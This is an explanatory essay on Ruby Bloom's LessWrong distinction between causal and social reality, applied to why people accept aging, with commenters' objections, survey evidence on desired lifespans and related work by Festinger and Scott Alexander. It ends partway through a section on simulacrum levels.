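# Causal reality and social reality: Ruby Bloom's distinction

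## What the post says

In *Causal Reality vs Social Reality*, a LessWrong post from June 2019, Ruby Bloom distinguished two ways in which people decide what is true, good and possible. People who rely on causal reality look to how the physical world works, while people who rely on social reality look to what others do and approve of. Bloom used the distinction to explain why people watch their relatives age and die, yet hardly any of them demand a cure, which had baffled him for years.

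LessWrong is an online forum whose members try to hold true beliefs and get better at reaching their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, founded it in 2009 with essays from an older blog, Overcoming Bias, according to a history of the site on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bloom, who signs his posts as Ruby, had recently joined the team that runs LessWrong when he wrote about the two realities. He took charge of the website in 2021, when the team reorganized as Lightcone Infrastructure. In the post, he assumed that most of his readers were causal reasoners and described everybody else to them.

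Bloom credits the idea to Romeo Stevens, another member of the community, who had remarked to him that most people live in social reality and only a minority live in causal reality. Bloom does not recall Stevens saying much more, so the definitions and examples are Bloom's attempt to work out what Stevens had in mind. He calls the result a new model that is "rough around the joints", but he thinks there is something real in it.

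### The two frames

The basic things in causal reality are particles and fields, which interact according to laws. A dropped object falls, and a person who loses too much blood dies, whatever anyone thinks. Bloom includes mathematics and logic here because they also seem to hold independently of the minds that grasp them. He sees trusting modus ponens (the rule that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q") as not very different from trusting Newton's laws.

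The rest of the causal frame follows from that starting point. A thing is good if it has effects that one likes, so a coat is good because it keeps its wearer warm in winter. A claim is true if it fits the external world. Evidence and reasoning are ways of finding out whether it does, and they are trusted because they produce good predictions. An option is available if it can be done, even if nobody has ever done it. Scientists and engineers have to think this way to do their work, and Bloom adds that everyone does it some of the time. For example, people keep their hands out of fires because they expect to get hurt, not because of custom.

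In social reality, the basic things are people and their beliefs, judgments, roles, relationships and culture. The most important fact about any object or idea is how people relate to it, such as whether they welcome it or find it weird. "Good" means what others collectively judge to be good. Truth is what other people think and how they behave, and an argument becomes valid when the crowd accepts it. A person considers the options that people nearby already take, and something that nobody does will probably not come to mind.

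Other LessWrong writers use "social reality" more narrowly than Bloom does. LessWrong's *Social Reality* page, which collects posts on the subject, defines it as whatever exists to the extent that people believe in it, which would cover a currency or a reputation. Bloom's term includes a way of judging everything, even things that don't depend on belief, such as the warmth of a coat or the biology of aging.

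Bloom uses the word "reality" in two senses. Sometimes it means a world, made either of particles or of people, and sometimes it means the habit of making choices by reference to that world. Most of his argument relies on the second sense, which he also calls a frame. He thinks people in the social frame are still subject to physics, but look to the world of people when they make decisions.

### A house, a pair of shoes and an argument

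Bloom's first illustration is a person who has to build a house in a town where people usually build with brick or straw. In the causal frame, the builder compares the properties, costs and benefits of the two materials, and may think of stone while doing so. The builder notes that nobody in town has built with stone, but wonders whether it might be worth the trouble anyway. In the social frame, the builder asks how a brick or straw house would reflect on its owner and what the neighbors would think of each. Stone most likely never comes up. If it does, the builder is very cautious about it, because without a precedent the builder can't predict how people will respond.

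The important difference here is that the social builder has never weighed the merits of stone, and so has no reasons against it that an advocate of stone houses could answer. Bloom relies on the same point later when he discusses aging.

His second example is buying Vibrams, shoes with a separate compartment for each toe, which look odd but which many wearers find comfortable. A causal shopper asks how comfortable they are, whether they are good for the feet and what they cost. That shopper may also ask what friends will say. Bloom says this question belongs in the causal frame too, because teasing is an effect of wearing the shoes and the shopper may dislike it. The shopper weighs it with the other drawbacks and may decide that the comfort is worth some mockery.

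Social shoppers first ask what kind of person wears the shoes, what kind of person they will become by wearing them, and whether that suits the position they are trying to hold. They give these questions the most weight. Comfort matters only when all else is equal, so in effect it decides between shoes that other people would rate about the same. For causal shoppers, by contrast, enough comfort can outweigh a good deal of teasing. Bloom grants that both kinds of shopper will have many of the same thoughts, but says the thoughts will differ in order and intensity. When a commenter asked him to say more about social pressure in favor of the shoes, Bloom answered that the example was meant only to show that a causal reasoner can trade social considerations off against non-social ones.

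The third illustration concerns arguments. Bloom imagines a listener who admits to finding no fault in a piece of reasoning, even calls it a very fine argument, and then asks "who takes this seriously?" and whether any experts support it. On Bloom's reading, the listener treats the argument as a game and concedes that the speaker has won by its rules, but won't change what they believe or do outside the game until other people have judged the argument. A speaker who responds by improving the argument has therefore misunderstood what the listener needs.

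### The argument about aging

With this in hand Bloom returns to his puzzle. He never sets the argument out as a list, and some of what it needs appears only in his replies to commenters. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Science and technology have advanced so far in the last few centuries that a cure for aging is conceivable, and nobody can be reasonably certain that it is impossible.
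2. People suffer badly when their relatives decline and die, and in that position they act even on small chances.
3. People would therefore press for a cure if they thought that one might be possible.
4. Most people do not press for one.
5. So most people do not treat a cure as possible.
6. They do not treat it as possible because nobody around them does.

Bloom supports the opening claim with a list of things that would once have sounded absurd: aircraft, moon landings, artificial hearts, gene editing, and lifespans already double those of most of history. He claims only a non-trivial chance of a cure, which is enough for his argument because of what he believes about grief. Relatives at a bedside tell doctors to keep trying "so long as there's a chance", and afterwards they torment themselves over whether they could have done something. He expects people in this state to be emotional and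 unstrategic. He regards attention to the exact size of a chance as itself a causal habit, and he doesn't expect most people to have it, so he doesn't expect them to dismiss a remote prospect as a careful reasoner might.

Bloom picked death as his example because it is personal and painful, and because wanting a cure requires no altruism. A person could want one just for their grandmother. If people ever show what they think is possible, they should show it when the problem is death.

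In the post, Bloom writes of people who fail to "clamor in the streets", and several readers thought he was recommending protest. He explained in the comments that he meant the phrase figuratively, for strong feeling and for pushing in whatever way is available, with the sort of outrage that makes people ask why nobody has solved this yet. He was not telling anyone what to do. His model of human beings predicted a behavior that he did not observe, and he wanted to know what the model lacked. Whether marches would speed up medical research doesn't affect that question, because he never assumed that people choose their actions for their effectiveness.

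If people would press for a cure they thought possible, and they do not press for one, it follows that they do not think a cure is possible. Bloom's final claim, that they dismiss a cure because nobody around them believes in one, does not follow logically. He offers it as the best explanation, and commenters soon proposed others. To make it plausible, he writes for a while as someone inside the social frame. Such a person sees being born, going to school, working, retiring, getting old and sick, and dying as simply what people do, and what their parents and grandparents did.

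Bloom's evidence that people think this way comes from conversation. If he asked his parents or strangers on the street about radical life extension (medical treatment that slows, stops or reverses aging), he would expect them to say they had never thought about it, or had thought just long enough to notice that it is not a common belief. He would not expect them to have considered it and found it technically hopeless. In his experience, people do not respond with arguments about biology. He reports no survey, so the claim is only as strong as his impression of the people he has talked to.

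Bloom also explains why life extension can seem unreal in the social frame even though some people talk about it, often in public. In that frame, an option becomes real to people when it is taken by others who are like them and whose judgments they care about. Transhumanists, who favor using technology to overcome human limits such as aging, meet neither condition for most people. They seem more like goths, a club with a shared theme, and their talk of curing death is what members of that club say to each other. In a reply to a commenter, Bloom went further, saying that a person in the social frame may be unable even to recognize that someone works on life extension simply because they want people to live longer. Bloom also supposes that projections from physics and past technology are less real to such a person than Jon Snow, the *Game of Thrones* character, about whom the person at least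 has opinions.

### Tom Chivers's two reactions

The only extended testimony in the post comes from Tom Chivers, a British science journalist whose book *The AI Does Not Hate You* describes the community around LessWrong. In the passage Bloom quotes, Chivers goes through an exercise called internal double crux, in which a person argues for each of two conflicting intuitions in turn and looks for what divides them. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, guides him and asks what first comes to mind when he hears the phrase "Your children won't die of old age".

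Chivers has two reactions to the idea that his children will not die of old age. The first is that of course they will. He was almost 37, his grandfather had recently died and his parents were in their sixties, so he could see the whole course of a life. Each generation has different toys, such as iPhones instead of color televisions, but lives keep roughly the same shape. His second reaction is that he does not know how to argue against the idea. He accepts a solid chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, will arrive within a hundred years. If it does, he thinks it would very probably transform human life, possibly to the point of ending death from old age, either because machines kill everyone or because people upload their minds to computers. His children, middle-class and Western, will probably live long enough to see it. He concludes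 that there is a substantial chance they will not die of old age, which does not fit his "bucolic image of what humans do".

Bloom sees Chivers as trying to reconcile the two frames. In the comments, he points out that Chivers's first reaction includes nothing about physics, biology or technology and rests entirely on comparison with other people's lives. Bloom allows that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, but the past also includes enormous medical progress and a dramatic rise in lifespans, which Chivers's image of parents, children and grandchildren leaves out. Chivers's second reaction is causal throughout. He reasons from one probability to the next and reaches a conclusion that he accepts but cannot quite feel.

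This is thin evidence about people in general, since it is one writer's introspection during an exercise designed to bring out inner conflict. But it does make the hypothesis more precise. Chivers had followed the reasoning and agreed with it, yet still pictured an ordinary life. So one person can hold both frames, accepting every step of an argument in one while their expectations still come from the other.

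### Two morals and a concession

The first of Bloom's two lessons is a warning against getting too absorbed in social reality, because the external world primarily determines what happens and what is possible. He adds that what other people think is often Bayesian evidence, a reason to raise or lower one's estimate that something is true, but is never the truth itself. By that standard, a causal reasoner may also ask which experts support a claim, but would treat the answer as evidence about whether the claim is true, whereas the listener in Bloom's example substitutes it for the truth.

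Bloom's second lesson is for readers who mostly use the causal frame, as he believes most people on LessWrong do. They should be less surprised when their reasoning fails to persuade others, who outnumber them and choose their beliefs by a different process. "You really are the weirdo here", he tells them. He includes himself, and says in the comments that the question behind the post was why he differs from other people.

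Bloom admits that the post is somewhat negative about social reality, and he takes some of this back under the heading "Obviously, you need a bit of both". People have to understand and predict each other's judgments, both for their own wellbeing and to get anything done, and his post is itself an attempt to do so. He wonders whether a person who could ignore social reality altogether might produce especially great work, though he says it is too late for him to find out. He claims to know little about how the two realities interact. Facts about the physical world must somehow influence what people collectively believe, but he told one commenter that he did not yet have a clear model of how.

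## Does it explain why people accept aging?

Commenters on *Causal Reality vs Social Reality* challenged the main steps of Bloom's argument about aging, and pollsters have since gathered evidence that the commenters did not have.

### Would people push for a cure?

Zack M. Davis, a programmer who writes on LessWrong, pointed out that whether anyone can defeat aging is an empirical question, and the answer may be no. He imagined a world where a cure requires advanced molecular nanotechnology, but every civilization destroys itself soon after developing it. People in that world who dismiss life extension would be right, whatever their reasons. Bloom replied that hardly anyone dismisses life extension for that reason, and that even a chance of a cure is enough reason to demand an attempt. Davis answered that the size of the chance matters, but he agreed that life extension looks feasible.

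They disagreed more about what a believer in a cure would do. Davis argued that protest is a poor way to get a cure. A friend of his had founded a company that films water fleas to screen drugs for effects on aging, and Davis could trace each step from that work to a possible treatment. His own unpaid work on error messages for the Rust programming language might help a little, by making it easier to write software that such companies use. Or he could earn more and pay someone else to do research, if the research lacks money. Protest might win some government funding, but he expected narrower efforts to achieve more.

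Bloom's reply that people are not strategic anyway answers Davis, but the prediction that grieving people should rage against aging, even if it does no good, then rests on emotion alone. Davis thought they already do something similar. He quoted an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, in which doctors swap stories about families who demand hopeless treatments, such as a liver transplant for a patient who cannot walk, speak or breathe unaided. Davis asked what this was, if not outrage and action. Another commenter replied that such families want to show that they care, and never ask what would make their loved ones die less often.

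Those families have a doctor to shout at and a treatment to ask for. Ben Hoffman, who comments as Benquo, objected roughly that research on aging offers neither. He asked who people should be angry at because their grandmother keeps getting older, when for tens of thousands of years the only alternative was worse for her and there is no precedent for anything better. Bloom answered that anger does not always need a target, and that anyone who wants one can pick society, science, doctors or the neighbors. For precedent, he pointed again to the technology of the last few centuries. Hoffman replied that Bloom's "clamoring" has to mean something people can actually do. He argued that most people cannot reasonably think they know a cure is likely, and have no idea how to make the research happen. They do know how to draw attention to how bad death is, but he said the best result of that so far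 has been pyramids.

Hoffman's explanation is a serious rival to Bloom's because it doesn't assume that people are thinking in social terms. Someone who cares only about effects, but knows little biology and has no say over research budgets, would also do nothing about aging. Bloom partly conceded this, writing that if people fail to appreciate what science has achieved, the present state of things limits their thinking more than social reality does. A person can expect aging to continue because it always has, without considering what others think, and from the outside this looks the same as conformity.

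### Two social realities

Davis also doubted that the example contrasts a causal frame with a social one. He saw two social realities, one transhumanist and one mainstream. He thought that mainstream people mistake the customs of their tribe for laws of nature, and that transhumanists make a similar mistake when they substitute their customary optimism for engineering knowledge.

Bloom called this a reasonable point but thought the two groups still differ. Transhumanists may be biased and may repeat each other's approved arguments, but those arguments are about telomeres (the protective caps on chromosomes), long-lived turtles and experiments on worms. He thought mainstream opinion relies on how people have lived so far. Few transhumanists grew up among transhumanists, he added, and he would bet that many joined because they had reasoned for themselves that human life need not stay as it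 is. Davis did not count this in their favor. He argued that a belief that spreads between strangers, as in a cult, only has to be attractive, whereas one that parents pass to their children cannot do too much harm to the families who hold it, or it will die out with them.

Citing biology also doesn't prove that biology persuaded anyone. According to Bloom, people can treat arguments as moves in a game, and transhumanists could do this too. *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, a psychological study from 2020, compared life-extension supporters with students and online workers. When asked how ethical life extension is, supporters gave an average rating of 99 and students gave 40. The supporters' near-unanimity fits Davis's description of a group with its own orthodoxy, but people who already approve of life extension are also the most likely to join.

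The study's likelihood ratings are harder to fit with Bloom's argument. Supporters gave life extension an average of about 90, students 40 and online workers 45. The students and workers may never have considered life extension before, as Bloom would expect, but when asked, they did not treat it as impossible.

### Why global warming and not aging?

One commenter asked why far more people believe in fighting global warming than in fighting aging, when both causes rest on scientific premises. Causal thinkers may have drawn social thinkers into the climate movement by social means, but that doesn't explain why opponents of aging failed to do the same. The commenter added that even among causal thinkers, far more people deplore global warming than aging. This is the strongest counterexample in the thread, because the difference between the frames cannot explain a difference among causal thinkers.

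Bloom suggested three reasons. Climate campaigners defend nature as it is against human action, whereas opponents of aging want to change nature. Pollution is easy to understand, and people already regarded it as bad. Global warming can be seen as a moral failing of humanity, which fits many existing stories, while stories about the search for eternal youth tend to end badly.

Another commenter doubted that science motivates most climate campaigners at all. By some measures, they said, human disruption of the nitrogen cycle is a bigger environmental problem, yet it has no comparable movement. Companies that sell solar cells gain when people worry about carbon dioxide, and nobody gains in the same way from worry about nitrogen. This supports Bloom's view that evidence alone does not decide what the public cares about, but the explanation is commercial interest, which his post does not discuss.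 His own three reasons are about how well an idea fits what people already believe.

Bloom had no model of how facts get into social reality. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, describes one possible mechanism, in which a few people's actions spread through a crowd. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

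Granovetter then changes one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is now willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. An observer who saw one crowd riot and the other stand still would probably conclude, wrongly, that the two crowds wanted very different things.

In Bloom's terms, the people with a threshold of 0 could be those who act on physical evidence alone. When a fact leads them to act, others become more willing to join. People might then have been about equally concerned in private about global warming and aging, but with global warming each group that joined was large enough to bring in the next, while with aging a gap in the thresholds stopped the process. The model could also explain why the two causes fared differently among causal thinkers, because Granovetter's thresholds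 do not require conformity. A person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for them, so someone who reasons entirely about effects may still wait for a crowd because a lone protest achieves nothing. However, the model describes when people act, not how they come to believe that a cure is possible. It would also fit almost any outcome unless someone measured the thresholds.

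### What people say about longer lives

The commenters were guessing at what the public thinks, though Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) already contained some of the evidence they needed. Pew, an American polling organization, telephoned 2,012 US adults in March and April 2013. It found that 54% had heard nothing about possible new treatments that would let people live much longer, 38% had heard a little, and 7% a lot. This matches Bloom's guess that most people on the street would never have given radical life extension much thought.

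Pew's respondents also doubted that it would come soon, with 73% saying the average American would probably or definitely not live to 120 by 2050. Yet 69% expected a cure for most cancers by then, and 71% expected artificial limbs to outperform natural ones. This favors Bloom, because people seem to project medical progress forward for cancer but not for aging. However, someone who expected a cure for aging within a century could still doubt that the average person would live to 120 by 2050. So we can't tell from the answers how many people see no chance at all, which is what Bloom's argument needs.

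In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley think that many people wrongly assume aging is fixed. The body matures by following its genes, but it declines because damage builds up faster than it can repair it. Kuruc and Manley suggest that people see growing up and growing old as one long process. Some mammals stay healthy more than 100 times as long as others, so the rate of decline can vary greatly. If Kuruc and Manley are right, ignorance of biology explains some of the indifference that Bloom attributes to the social frame.

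#### How long people want to live

Many people say they do not want a much longer life, which is a bigger problem for Bloom. When Pew asked respondents whether they personally would want treatments that slow aging and let them live to at least 120, 38% said yes and 56% said no. Among those who had heard at least a little about the idea, 45% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had heard nothing. Hearing about the treatments may make people want them more, or people who like the idea may read more about it.

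In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked 8,750 US adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The median answer was 90. A quarter chose 80 or younger, 29% chose 81 to 90, and 27% chose 91 to 100. Only 5% wanted to live to 121 or beyond.

If most people want to live to about 90, we need no special explanation for why they don't demand 150. Bloom could reply that the frame has shaped this wish, since American life expectancy is about 78 and people want to live a little longer than those around them. Japanese survey data do not fit that reply. *How Long Would You Like to Live?*, a study of desired lifespan and mortality, cites a 2018 internet survey of 1,500 Japanese people who wanted to live to 77.1 on average, when life expectancy was 81.1 for Japanese men and 87.3 for women. Shorter desired lifespans were associated with anxiety about old age, money trouble,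 illness, loss of autonomy and loneliness.

These worries suggest that people may be refusing extra years of frailty rather than extra years as such. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested this by promising good health in the question. According to *Bridging expectations and science*, a 2025 review, 65.3% of respondents preferred a lifespan of 85 years with no promise of health. With physical and mental health assured, 79.7% wanted to live past 120, and 53.1% wanted to live indefinitely. These respondents seem to have cared far more about avoiding decline than about keeping to a normal lifespan.

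A newer survey from Singapore found far less enthusiasm. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,003 adults interviewed at home in 2024. They were asked how long they would want to live if they could keep their best physical and mental health forever. About 65% chose more than 60 and up to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. Fear of frailty cannot easily explain these answers, because the question assumed lasting good health. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that culture may play a part, which is compatible with Bloom's account, though culture could also shape how much people value a long life.

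Rosenthal and colleagues also asked about medicines for chronic diseases, such as diabetes drugs, that might help healthy people stay healthy. About a third of respondents were willing to take them. People who worried about chronic disease and thought the drugs would work were more willing, and those who saw health risks or ethical problems were less willing. How long people wanted to live made no difference. So when a researcher asks about a specific medicine, people seem to weigh its effects, much as Bloom's causal shopper does. Bloom could accept this, because his argument is mainly about options that nobody has presented to people.

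#### What people think others want

Pew's 2013 survey comes close to directly testing Bloom's explanation. Only 38% of respondents wanted the treatments for themselves and 56% did not, but 68% thought most other people would want them. If people were turning down life extension to fit in, we would expect them to think others reject it. Yet at least 24% of all respondents must have refused the treatments while thinking most people would want them.

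This is a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. In this case, respondents underestimated how common reluctance was. Telling people what others really think would therefore not uncover hidden demand for a cure, and might even weaken existing demand. The result is weaker evidence against a narrower version of Bloom's claim, in which people copy what others visibly do. Someone can believe that everybody would take a longevity drug if one existed, and still never think of asking for the research because nobody they know is asking for it. Some respondents may also have answered modestly about themselves and more frankly about everyone else.

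#### Objections to longer lives

Many of Pew's respondents had objections about the treatments' effects. Two-thirds thought that only wealthy people would get the treatments, that scientists would offer them before fully understanding the health effects, and that longer lives would strain natural resources. A smaller majority, 58%, called the treatments "fundamentally unnatural", which fits Bloom's suggestion that people resist changes to nature. However, Pew wrote these statements, based partly on earlier open-ended interviews, and asked respondents whether they agreed. Their answers do not show whether concerns about fairness or safety put them off the idea, or whether they disliked it first and then accepted reasons against it.

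Religion explains less than one might expect. Bloom wrote in a November 2025 follow-up post that accepting death makes more sense for people who believe in a soul and an afterlife. But among Pew's respondents, 39% of those who believed in life after death wanted the treatments, compared with 37% of those who did not believe in it.

Much more of the public supports work on aging when the question is about disease. Kuruc and Manley cite a 2022 poll by Public Policy Polling, which described cellular aging as the root cause of cancer, Alzheimer's and other illnesses. 69% of respondents supported research to treat the aging process as a way to prevent or delay these illnesses, and 8% opposed it. Half thought that more funding should be a government priority. In Europe, *Healthy aging and geroscience* (Piau and Vellas, 2026) reports a survey of 12,078 adults in six countries, in which 84% agreed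 that helping people to "age well" should be a major national priority. Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and it shows much less feeling than the outrage Bloom expected. But the results suggest that many people would welcome some of the research he has in mind, as long as its stated purpose is to keep them well.

Kuruc and Manley explain the difference partly by what people regard as normal. Death from old age seems natural, whereas Alzheimer's seems like something that has gone wrong. They ask readers to imagine that humans had evolved to stay healthy for 20 years longer, so that the decline people now suffer at 70 came at 90. Nobody in that world would want to bring the decline forward to make life more meaningful, and if a virus threatened to do so, people would "move mountains to find a cure". Habit alone could produce this reaction, even if nobody sought other people's approval.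 To separate habit from Bloom's explanation, researchers could ask people who refuse life extension whether they would change their minds if their friends and relatives began to take the treatment.

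## Whether the two can be separated, and how simulacrum levels divide them

Several readers of Bloom's post agreed that people differ in roughly the way he described, but doubted that there are two realities. One commenter on *Causal Reality vs Social Reality* wrote that all of reality is causal, but that only some of it is simple enough for people to model explicitly and calculate with. Other parts, including human behavior, are so complicated that our brains handle them with models we can't inspect. On this view, a person who avoids being weird is still reasoning about cause and effect, using a rule of thumb about how other people react. The commenter thought this rule was far better than one that leads people to yell in the street about mortality.

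Bloom's examples partly support this, since his causal shopper can count teasing as a drawback of odd shoes. Another commenter, who had worn Vibrams since about 2011, said the shoes also had a social benefit because they gave strangers an easy way to start a conversation.

Faller's *Are There Really Social Causes?* addresses a more technical, philosophical version of the problem. Social properties, such as being a landlord, seem to make things happen. But whether someone is a landlord depends on the society around them, and there are good reasons to doubt that such a property has any causal power of its own. Faller argues that social causation happens at the level where social properties are intrinsic, meaning that they don't depend on anything outside the thing that has them. That thing is presumably a group or a whole society, not one person within it. If Faller is right, social reality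 has real causes and effects, and "causal" is a poor name for the half of Bloom's distinction that leaves society out.

### Changing every record

*Snippets on Living In Reality*, a 2025 LessWrong essay, offers a better way to separate the two worlds. It compares social reality to the Harry Potter universe. Both exist mainly in text, speech and imagination, and both match the physical world wherever nothing pushes them away from it, so they contain mostly the same cities. The essay then imagines that someone changes every copy of the Harry Potter books and films, and everybody's memories of them. This would change the Harry Potter universe itself, because it consists of nothing else. But changing every photograph, diagram and memory of the night sky would not change the stars, so people would be very confused when they looked up the next night.

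The test has a clear result for Bloom's main example. If everyone forgot that people grow old, they would still age and would soon notice, but the retirement age of 65 would no longer exist if everyone forgot it.

Money is a harder case for Bloom's distinction. One commenter, scaphandre, listed money, fun and perhaps human value as things that seem to be grounded in social reality. Another compared paper money to an emperor who declares a piece of paper worth a piece of gold and threatens to execute anyone else who makes one. By the essay's test, a banknote's value is social. But someone who wants to know whether a shop will take the note has to ask what other people believe, and here their belief is the fact in question. Bloom's rule that opinions are evidence about reality, but never reality itself, therefore fails for money, though it works for the biology of aging.

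Many things belong partly to both worlds. The essay says that Google Maps "lives in reality", and a commenter replied that it also contains political borders and restaurant names. The test still separates the two worlds fairly well, but it doesn't separate Bloom's two frames, because a person can think about banknotes in terms of effects and about aging in terms of custom.

The essay does make a claim about people, but on very little evidence. Its author overheard some women discussing a conference, and one of them seemed able to talk only about how impressive the speakers were, as if she had not perceived what they said. The author admits that the speakers may have had nothing else to offer. The woman may also have found their credentials more fun to talk about.

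### A scale instead of two types

Some commenters defended the distinction by treating it as a matter of degree. One pictured a normal distribution in which most people pay attention to both realities and a few at each end give one far more weight, probably because of what they were rewarded for early in life. This commenter found the idea useful for noticing when two people are talking past each other.

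Another commenter compared Bloom's distinction to two stages in the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of adult development. People in the earlier stage define themselves through others' expectations, while people in the later stage have worked out their own standards. People who retake Kegan's assessment tend to get similar results, which the commenter took as a sign that the difference is real. Similar results show that the assessment measures something stable, but not that it measures Bloom's distinction.

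It may also be hard for people to tell where they fall on such a scale, because they might mistake their own social reasons for practical ones. Davis gave the example of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink that he thought probably sells to the same sort of customer as Vibrams. Some people surely drink it because it is quicker than cooking, but Davis had ten unopened cases of it behind him, which he took as uncomfortable evidence that he had fallen for clever marketing to contrarian nerds.

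Psychologists had a scale of this kind long before LessWrong existed. Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, contrasted physical and social reality in his 1950 paper *Informal Social Communication*, which the blog post *Informal Soc-Com* (2016) quotes at length. *Leon Festinger*, a memoir from the US National Academies, describes the paper as his first theoretical work in social psychology. Festinger asked what makes people feel that their opinions are valid, and argued that the less they can rely on physical reality, the more they rely on social reality. At one end of his scale is someone who wonders whether a surface will break. They can hit it with a hammer, and once it has broken, it will matter little if somebody else calls it unbreakable. At the other end is someone who thinks things would be better if the loser of an election had won. They can't test that physically, so the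 opinion feels valid if the people around them share it.

Bloom mostly sorts people, whereas Festinger's scale ranks beliefs, so the same person can rely on a physical test for one question and on friends for another. Whether a cure for aging is possible is a physical question, but ordinary people have no way to test it, so on Festinger's account we should expect them to look to each other. That would explain much of what puzzled Bloom without assuming that most people generally think differently from him.

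Festinger also anticipated Bloom's point about whose opinions count. According to the summary of his social comparison theory in *Using Social Psychology Principles to Develop Emotionally Intelligent Healthcare Leaders*, people compare themselves with others who are similar to them or whom they admire. In 1950, Festinger gave the example of a Ku Klux Klan member, who needs other Klansmen to share his racial attitudes but does not need a northern liberal to share them. By the same logic, transhumanists can feel sure of themselves as long as they agree with each other, which fits Davis's view that they have their own social reality.

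### Asking for experts

As with the election, listeners can't directly test most arguments. Bloom describes someone who calls an argument very fine and then asks which experts support it. The example was meant to show the social frame at work, but one commenter said they often do the same thing because they may suspect an argument is wrong and lack the expertise, time or verbal skill to show why. For them, asking about experts is a quick way to find someone who can.

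Scott Alexander makes the fullest case for this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted in June 2019, the same month as Bloom's post. When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's alternative history of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which persuaded him so thoroughly that he couldn't believe he had been taken in. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive. Their theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and would simply believe the professors.

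Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. A piece of evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely to turn up when the belief is true than when it is false:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × (chance of a convincing argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

If arguments for false claims about ancient history sound as good to him as arguments for true ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who gave Velikovsky a 2% chance of being right before reading the book should still give him 2% afterwards, however brilliant it seemed.

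Alexander says that when someone insists on presenting such an argument, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and refuse to change his mind. This is almost exactly what Bloom's listener does. But Alexander's reasons are causal by Bloom's definition, because they concern how reliably he can judge what is true. He could accept Bloom's rule about evidence in full, since he trusts archaeologists as a guide to what happened in the Bronze Age and does not think their agreement made it happen. Observers could tell the two kinds of listener apart by how they react to learning that the experts had poor evidence. Alexander would trust the experts less, whereas a listener for whom acceptance is truth would carry on as before.

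Alexander says medicine is another field where false theories can sound very convincing to non-specialists, so a person who hears about telomeres and shrugs may be being sensible. But this reasoning applies only to people who have heard the arguments, and Bloom was mainly complaining about people who had never considered the question.

Alexander doesn't want everyone to behave this way. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and mainly distrusts it in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He thinks that people who take every good argument seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky. But they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong, and publicize the possibility enough that normal people start to consider it.

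### Caring how other people feel

Bloom warned readers not to get sucked in by social reality. One commenter, partly playing devil's advocate, asked whether social reality might be what people care about most. Happiness, love and meaning depend largely on how people feel about each other. Someone with little power might reasonably decide that getting along with others is the best contribution they can make.

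Bloom replied that he cares about experiences and preferences, which exist in causal reality just as minds do. Getting along seemed to him more like a means. He also thought that social reality often makes people miserable, and that most people in it pursue their own position rather than the good of the group. The commenter found it suspicious to work for a world where people feel togetherness while cutting yourself off from the feeling. You would lose first-hand knowledge of what it is and how it comes about. This is a causal argument for paying attention to social life, and Bloom's definitions leave room for it, since one of the effects people like is each other's happiness. People move into the social frame only when they let others decide what is worth caring about.

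A hard case soon came up in the thread. Davis opened his first comment with "What? Why?", and Bloom found the tone combative and asked for more charity. Davis held that whether he respected Bloom as a thinker was off-topic, because showing why a claim is wrong is not a personal attack. Bloom answered that he chooses whom to talk to largely by whether they act as though they respect him. As the argument grew more heated, Bloom wrote that he was tempted to ban Davis from his posts and would probably ban him from the whole site if it were up to him. He feared that LessWrong would lose many potential contributors because of comments like these. On July 2, 2019, he added a note saying that he had gone too far, and he later apologized. He wrote that he had felt disproportionately attacked, and that it would probably have been bad if he could have used the site's norms to silence Davis. Davis accepted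 the apology. Looking back in 2023, he found it ironic that they had fought about this under a post on causal and social reality, and thought the subject might have made him more rigid.

Davis and Bloom each appealed to both causal and social reality. Bloom argued from effects when he predicted that people who feel attacked would become defensive or leave, and that fewer mistakes would come to light as a result. Davis judged the exchange a "victory" partly by its karma scores, the votes that readers give to comments. A moderator could not have used the two labels to tell whose prediction about the site was right.

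### Four ways to mention a lion

Simulacrum levels, which Hoffman and Jessica Taylor adapted from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, sort statements by how they relate to the truth and to social position. Suppose that someone in a band of hunter-gatherers says, "There's a lion across the river." On Hoffman's definitions, the sentence can work in four ways:

1. The speaker has seen a lion and wants the others to know, so that they can plan around it.
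2. The speaker wants to keep the others off the far bank, perhaps to hoard the food there, and mentions a lion whether or not there is one. The trick works because the listeners still take the sentence as a report about a lion.
3. The sentence has become a way of siding with the people who oppose crossing. Listeners hear a call to stay, and anyone who offers to go and look seems naive or disloyal.
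4. The speaker has no real loyalty to that side either, and says it because opposing the crossing is a good move today. The aim is to think a little ahead of everyone else, but not too far.

Statements at level 3 still look like descriptions. Hoffman's example is the medical profession. The usual justification for physicians' privileges is that physicians are experts at healing, but nobody can gain those privileges just by giving clear evidence that they can heal people.

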